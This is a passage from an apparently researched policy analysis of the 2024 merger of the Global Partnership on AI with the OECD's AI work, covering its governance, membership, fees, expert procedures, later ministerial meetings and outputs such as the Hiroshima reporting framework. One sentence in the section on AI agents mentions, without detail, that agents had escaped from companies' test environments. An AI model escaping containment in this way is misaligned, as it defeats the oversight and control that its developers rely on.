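At the New Delhi summit, India proposed a small working group on GPAI's future structure, and both the ministers and the Executive Council welcomed the idea. Eighteen of the 29 members joined at first. The group met five times between January and May 2024 to discuss what members wanted from GPAI, how countries should take part and how to govern it.

On 7 March the group gave the Executive Council two options:

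- GPAI could keep its governance structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD.
- GPAI and the OECD could create a new joint body under the GPAI name.

Both options would have changed the existing arrangement, in which GPAI was separate but had a secretariat at the OECD. The failed talks of 2023 had probably ruled out keeping it.

The Executive Council chose the joint body the same day. The public record does not show which option each government favoured or whether there was a vote. Time must have been a factor, because the extension had less than four months left. A separate GPAI would have needed to find a new host for its secretariat and replace the OECD's administrative services in that time.

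The council sent the plan back to the working group with a list of priorities. It wanted the new body to keep GPAI's "identity and brand", include a wide range of countries, serve its members, and make it easy to work with the experts and their support centres. The secretariat's summary of this list did not include the word "independent", which the ministers had used in December.

After that, the main disagreement was over the support centres. On 4 June the Executive Council approved the plan on condition that the secretariat clarify their role, and the final version gave each centre a seat on the new steering group. The Montreal centre planned to develop more projects of its own and find more varied funding, which would make it less dependent on GPAI.

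The council approved the final text on 26 June. It then went to the ministers, who had until 28 June to comment, and silence would count as approval. The hosting agreement expired on 30 June. The ministers were therefore most likely announcing a decision they had already made when they met again in New Delhi on 3 July, although the Indian government's press release, *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council* (Press Information Bureau, 2024), presented the consensus as the outcome of that meeting.

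### The report of a "global AI regulator"

The Indian news site Firstpost described the deal very differently on the day of that meeting. Its article *US, France, Canada, UK, Korea, and others back India's bid* (2024) reported that India was seeking to make GPAI the leading authority on AI, including its regulation. It cited unnamed "government insiders" for the claim that the United States, France, Japan, Brazil and others had agreed. The headline called GPAI "the global AI regulator". The article also reported, without naming a source, that India proposed to expand GPAI to nearly 44 countries by early 2025 and to 65 by February.

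The documents do not support the claim about regulation. The concept note that the Executive Council had approved a week earlier gives GPAI no power to regulate. The new body was to produce reports, guidance, events and databases, and its members would decide by consensus. The official papers give 44 as the membership on the first day, because that many countries belonged to the OECD, GPAI or both. Neither the concept note nor the OECD's announcement includes a target of 65.

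The officials may have been describing the same merger from opposite directions. Firstpost wrote of "including OECD nations in GPAI" and of bringing other AI bodies under GPAI, whereas Wyckoff wrote of GPAI merging with the OECD's work. Both descriptions fit the plan, because the new body would have GPAI's name and the OECD's staff, budget and rules. India's electronics and IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, preferred the more flattering description, writing in his foreword to the summit report from GPAI (2024) that the consensus "underscores India's leadership in the global AI discourse".

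GPAI is well short of 65 members, if that was ever a firm goal. The OECD now lists 46 countries and the European Union as GPAI members.

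## How the merged partnership works and what it has done

GPAI's ministers announced the merger at a summit in New Delhi on 3–4 July 2024. In the 2024 Declaration, GPAI's members committed to consensus, equal treatment and a single community of experts. The working rules are in an annex, which is the concept note that the Executive Council had approved a week earlier.

The European Union, a GPAI member in its own right, approved both texts three weeks after the summit. EU ambassadors decided on 24 July to put them to a written vote, with answers due in two days, according to the Council of the European Union's *Written procedure to approve the Global India AI Summit Ministerial Declaration* (2024). Every delegation voted in favour. The Council's notice of the result, *End of written procedure* (2024), calls the texts "non-binding instruments". Neither is a treaty, so a government can stop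 taking part in GPAI without breaching one, as it could before the merger.

### Who decides

The concept note by GPAI's secretariat sets up three governing bodies:

- The Plenary, made up of all member governments, does most of the work. It meets at least twice a year, agrees the work programme and budget, admits new members and approves reports.
- The Steering Group prepares the Plenary's decisions, in roughly monthly meetings, but makes none itself. It includes some of the governments, the co-chairs of the expert groups and the three support centres.
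- The Council is the meeting of ministers. It gives general direction and endorses what the Plenary has done. The secretariat expected it to meet every year and adopt a statement or declaration each time.

Business, trade unions, civil society and technical organisations have places in all three. In the Plenary they can speak but do not take part in decisions.

Under the old rules, a two-thirds majority could settle a disputed question. The Plenary now needs consensus, even to admit a member, so any one government can block a proposal. This changed the position of the six countries outside the OECD more than anything else in the deal. In 2023, blocking a proposal would have taken ten of the 29 members if all of them voted, so those six could not have done it alone. Since the merger, any one of them can. The change increased every member's formal power, including that of the six, even though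 their share of the membership fell.

The drawback appeared within five months. In July 2024 the ministers had reaffirmed both the OECD Recommendation on AI and a similar text on AI ethics from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. When ministers from the enlarged membership met in Belgrade that December, someone suggested mentioning the UNESCO text again. The chair kept to the negotiated draft because members were "not fully aligned" on the suggestion, according to the meeting record (GPAI, 2024), which does not identify the objectors.

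### Equal footing and the membership fee

"Equal footing" means that the partnership treats OECD and non-OECD members alike in discussions, decisions and the choice of new members. The secretariat was also arranging to make citizens of every member country eligible for its jobs, which matters because its staff draft most of the reports.

Members have equal standing only within the partnership. They approve its budget, but that budget is part of the overall OECD budget, which only OECD members adopt. India, which is not an OECD member, can block the partnership's work programme but cannot vote on the larger budget that funds it.

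| | GPAI in 2023 | The merged GPAI |
|---|---|---|
| Countries, besides the EU | 28 | 44 in July 2024, now 46 |
| Of these, outside the OECD | 6 (21%) | 6 (14%), now 8 (17%) |
| Disputed decisions | Two-thirds majority | Consensus |
| Yearly fee | EUR 54,000 | EUR 20,000, only for members that do not pay into the OECD's core budget |
| Experts | 100 to 150 | More than 500 |
| Reports under GPAI's name | Experts published them on their own responsibility | The Plenary has to approve them |

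Thirteen of the 16 countries that joined through the merger are European. OECD membership is a poor proxy for wealth, since Singapore is outside the OECD and Mexico is in it. By the World Bank's income groups at the time, seven of GPAI's 28 countries (25%) were middle-income before the merger, and nine of 44 (20%) were afterward. No low-income country belonged before or after the merger.

The fee for countries outside the OECD fell by 63%. Together the six would pay EUR 120,000 a year instead of EUR 324,000, a saving of EUR 34,000 each. That is small compared with the cost of sending officials and experts to take part, so the fee probably never determined whether a government joined.

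According to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, an applicant must accept GPAI's values and be able to nominate knowledgeable experts. A small ministry with few AI specialists could find the second condition harder to meet.

### What changed for the experts

The merger combined GPAI's Multistakeholder Experts Group with the OECD's expert network, ONE AI. GPAI brought four working groups and the OECD six, on subjects such as AI incidents, risk and computing power. Governments nominate experts, and the secretariat can invite others to fill gaps.

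A report now goes through more hands than it did in the old GPAI:

1. The secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts.
2. The Steering Group and then the Plenary comment on the outline.
3. The secretariat writes the report, in consultation with the experts.
4. The Plenary comments, and eventually approves the report for publication with the logos of both GPAI and the OECD.

Experts who want to avoid this can use the separate "affiliated" brand, which has its own logo and colours. They first inform the members through the secretariat, and members have three weeks to comment. The concept note gives members no explicit veto, but the partnership does not fund these projects, and a support centre that depends on its government for money might hesitate to proceed if that government objects.

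India preserved GPAI's name in the merger but accepted the end of GPAI's independence. Canada and France kept their centres, although the OECD secretariat took over much of the drafting. Governments that preferred the OECD got its staff, budget and procedures, and in return they gave six countries outside the OECD a veto. The experts now have regular access to officials, with less freedom to publish than before.

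### From Belgrade to New Delhi, with a gap in 2025

The new Plenary first met on 12–13 November 2024, and the Council met on 4 December in Belgrade, with Serbia presiding. The published list of delegations includes 36 of the 44 countries, including all six from outside the OECD. Six of the eight missing countries had joined through the merger, so some new members may not have been very interested yet.

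The Council met for two and a half hours and issued a declaration (GPAI, 2024). In it, the ministers confirmed that the partnership's official name was simply GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty". They also backed Serbia's effort to "drive consensus on its new model", which suggests that members had not settled everything in July. The ministers planned to meet again in Bratislava at the end of 2025.

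Before then, ministers met in Paris, apparently around the time of the AI Action Summit in February 2025. France hosted the meeting with Serbia and Slovakia, according to *Minister Bogdan Ivan spoke before over 50 ministers*, Outsourcing Today's report on the Romanian minister's speech there. The meeting does not seem to have been a formal session that adopted a text, because the OECD's list of GPAI declarations has none for 2025.

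In May 2025, Slovakia told other EU governments that it would host a GPAI summit in Bratislava on 25–26 November, with a ministerial Council and a "Bratislava Declaration" (Council of the European Union, *Global Partnership on AI Summit*, 2025). The programme covered computing power, energy, investment, farming, jobs and the experts' project on the safety of generative AI.

The event in Bratislava that week was about education. It consisted of a high-level summit on AI, a ministerial meeting on AI in education and an OECD forum on skills, according to Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training. Slovakia's education ministry and the OECD organised it, and more than 40 countries took part, according to *BratislavAI Forum 2025* (2025) by the public broadcaster STVR. Neither account mentions a GPAI Council, and neither GPAI nor Slovakia seems to have explained publicly what happened to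 the planned one. The partnership's regular budget does not cover Council meetings, so the host has to pay, and the yearly meeting depends on one or two governments staying committed.

The next Council on record met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, more than 14 months after Belgrade. India hosted it during the AI Impact Summit, and Singapore and South Korea, the co-chairs for 2026, presided over the closed session, which lasted two and a half hours. The co-chairs published a summary instead of a declaration. There appears to be no public record of a later Council in 2026.

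In the summary, GPAI's ministers welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as new members. Malta's Ministry for the Economy had announced the country's acceptance a week earlier in *Malta joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). Saudi Arabia is the first Arab member. Its AI authority said it had submitted more than 60 policies to the OECD's policy database, the third-highest number in the world, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join global AI partnership* (2026).

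Both countries are high-income, so neither helps fulfil the 2023 promise to focus on low- and middle-income members. Saudi Arabia's admission also shows how flexibly members apply their conditions. The founders wrote of "shared democratic values" in 2020, and the ministers in Belgrade reaffirmed the "values of democracy", but members then admitted an absolute monarchy by consensus. This could make it easier for other countries to join, but it weakens the argument that GPAI is a club of democracies.

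### Whether the United States still takes part

The OECD still lists the United States as a GPAI member, but how active it is at ministerial level is less certain. An American, Stephan Lang, led a delegation in Belgrade, but that was in the last weeks of the Biden administration. The summary of the February 2026 Council has no attendance list. South Korea's co-chair, Bae Kyunghoon, met the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios in New Delhi before the session, but the Korean report by DigitalToday (2026) does not say that Kratsios attended it.

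On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered American agencies to withdraw from 66 international bodies. The list in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) includes the IPCC, the climate panel on which Canada and France modeled their original proposal for GPAI. It does not include GPAI or the OECD, but Trump wrote that he was still reviewing further findings.

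Six weeks later Kratsios led the American delegation to the AI Impact Summit. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he recalled that Vice President Vance had tried to move the discussion "from safety to opportunity" in Paris the year before. *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (IANS, 2026) reported that he also told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." GPAI cannot govern anyone, which may be why the administration has left it alone. But the consensus rule gives Washington a veto over any attempt to strengthen it.

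### The work since the merger

In 2023 the ministers promised work on generative AI, access to resources and agriculture. The merged body has done the most work on generative AI, though much of it began elsewhere.

The merged partnership's main product is the Hiroshima reporting framework, a public questionnaire for organisations that develop or use advanced AI. The G7 asked the OECD for it so it could see whether companies follow the voluntary code of conduct from the Hiroshima AI Process. Organisations describe, among other things, how they identify risks, secure their systems, handle incidents and label AI-generated content. The OECD launched the framework in February 2025 and published 25 reports that year. In May 2026 it released a simpler version, with more tick-box answers and with questions that reflect the spread of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision).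 Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September 2026, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*.

The rise is modest, and the two figures are not quite comparable because the new version was meant to attract smaller companies. Companies also write the reports themselves. The reports let outsiders compare what companies claim to do, which was harder before, but a company with something to hide can leave it out or decline to take part.

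AI agents are the clearest case of GPAI keeping up with a subject that barely figured in 2023. The February 2026 Council made them a topic for further analysis. In September the OECD's AI site published *Governing with agentic AI*, a post on officials delegating work to agents. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* followed in December, after agents had escaped from companies' test environments. So far this work consists of commentary and analysis for governments, and GPAI's members have not adopted common rules or guidance on agents.

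On access to resources, GPAI has mostly shared information. The Council's project list includes live data on countries' computing capacity and AI investment, and a catalogue of tools for making AI trustworthy. In February 2026, at an event with Mozilla, Mistral AI and others, the OECD invited developers worldwide to add open-source tools to the catalogue (OECD, 2026). A government can use the data to see how far it is behind other countries, but GPAI does not provide it with computing power. The project list does not include pooled computing, which the experts had proposed in 2023.

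The AI Policy Toolkit may do more for poorer countries. It is an online guide that helps governments map their existing AI policies, choose priorities and find examples from elsewhere. The OECD developed it with countries outside GPAI and tested its features with future users at a workshop on Southeast Asia (OECD, 2026). The OECD scheduled the first release for a side event on 2 June 2026 (OECD, 2026), and the toolkit is now online. Countries can benefit from it without joining GPAI or paying a fee, so membership figures understate GPAI's usefulness to non-members. It is too early to know whether any government has changed a policy because of the toolkit.

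Work on agriculture has moved slowest and is still far from the higher yields and healthier soil that the ministers had in mind when they made it a priority in December 2023. They mentioned it again in Belgrade, and Slovakia planned sessions on it for the Bratislava summit. In February 2026 the Council still listed it as a project to examine AI's impact on farming "and other priority sectors". That afternoon, the Netherlands and the OECD held a public session on food systems, where speakers discussed national projects and ways to share farm data.

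### How far GPAI reaches

GPAI has 46 countries, over 50% more than in 2023. But the AI Impact Summit's declaration drew nearly twice as many supporters, in the same week and building as GPAI's Council meeting. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) puts the number at 89 signatories. Reported totals vary, and the figure may include organisations as well as countries, so it is best read as "almost 90".

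The comparison makes the summit look somewhat better than it should, because signing a declaration takes one decision, whereas GPAI's members accept conditions, nominate experts and attend meetings for years. But India had wanted GPAI to be the world's central forum on AI, and it used a different forum when it wanted to bring that many countries together in 2026.

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation, an intergovernmental body that China had proposed a year earlier. Ten of the founders are African, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), while GPAI still has only one African member, Senegal. The new organisation is untested, and its founders include Russia, Belarus and Venezuela, which would have trouble meeting GPAI's conditions on human rights. Two GPAI members,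 Brazil and Serbia, are also founders, and Serbia had co-chaired GPAI the year before.
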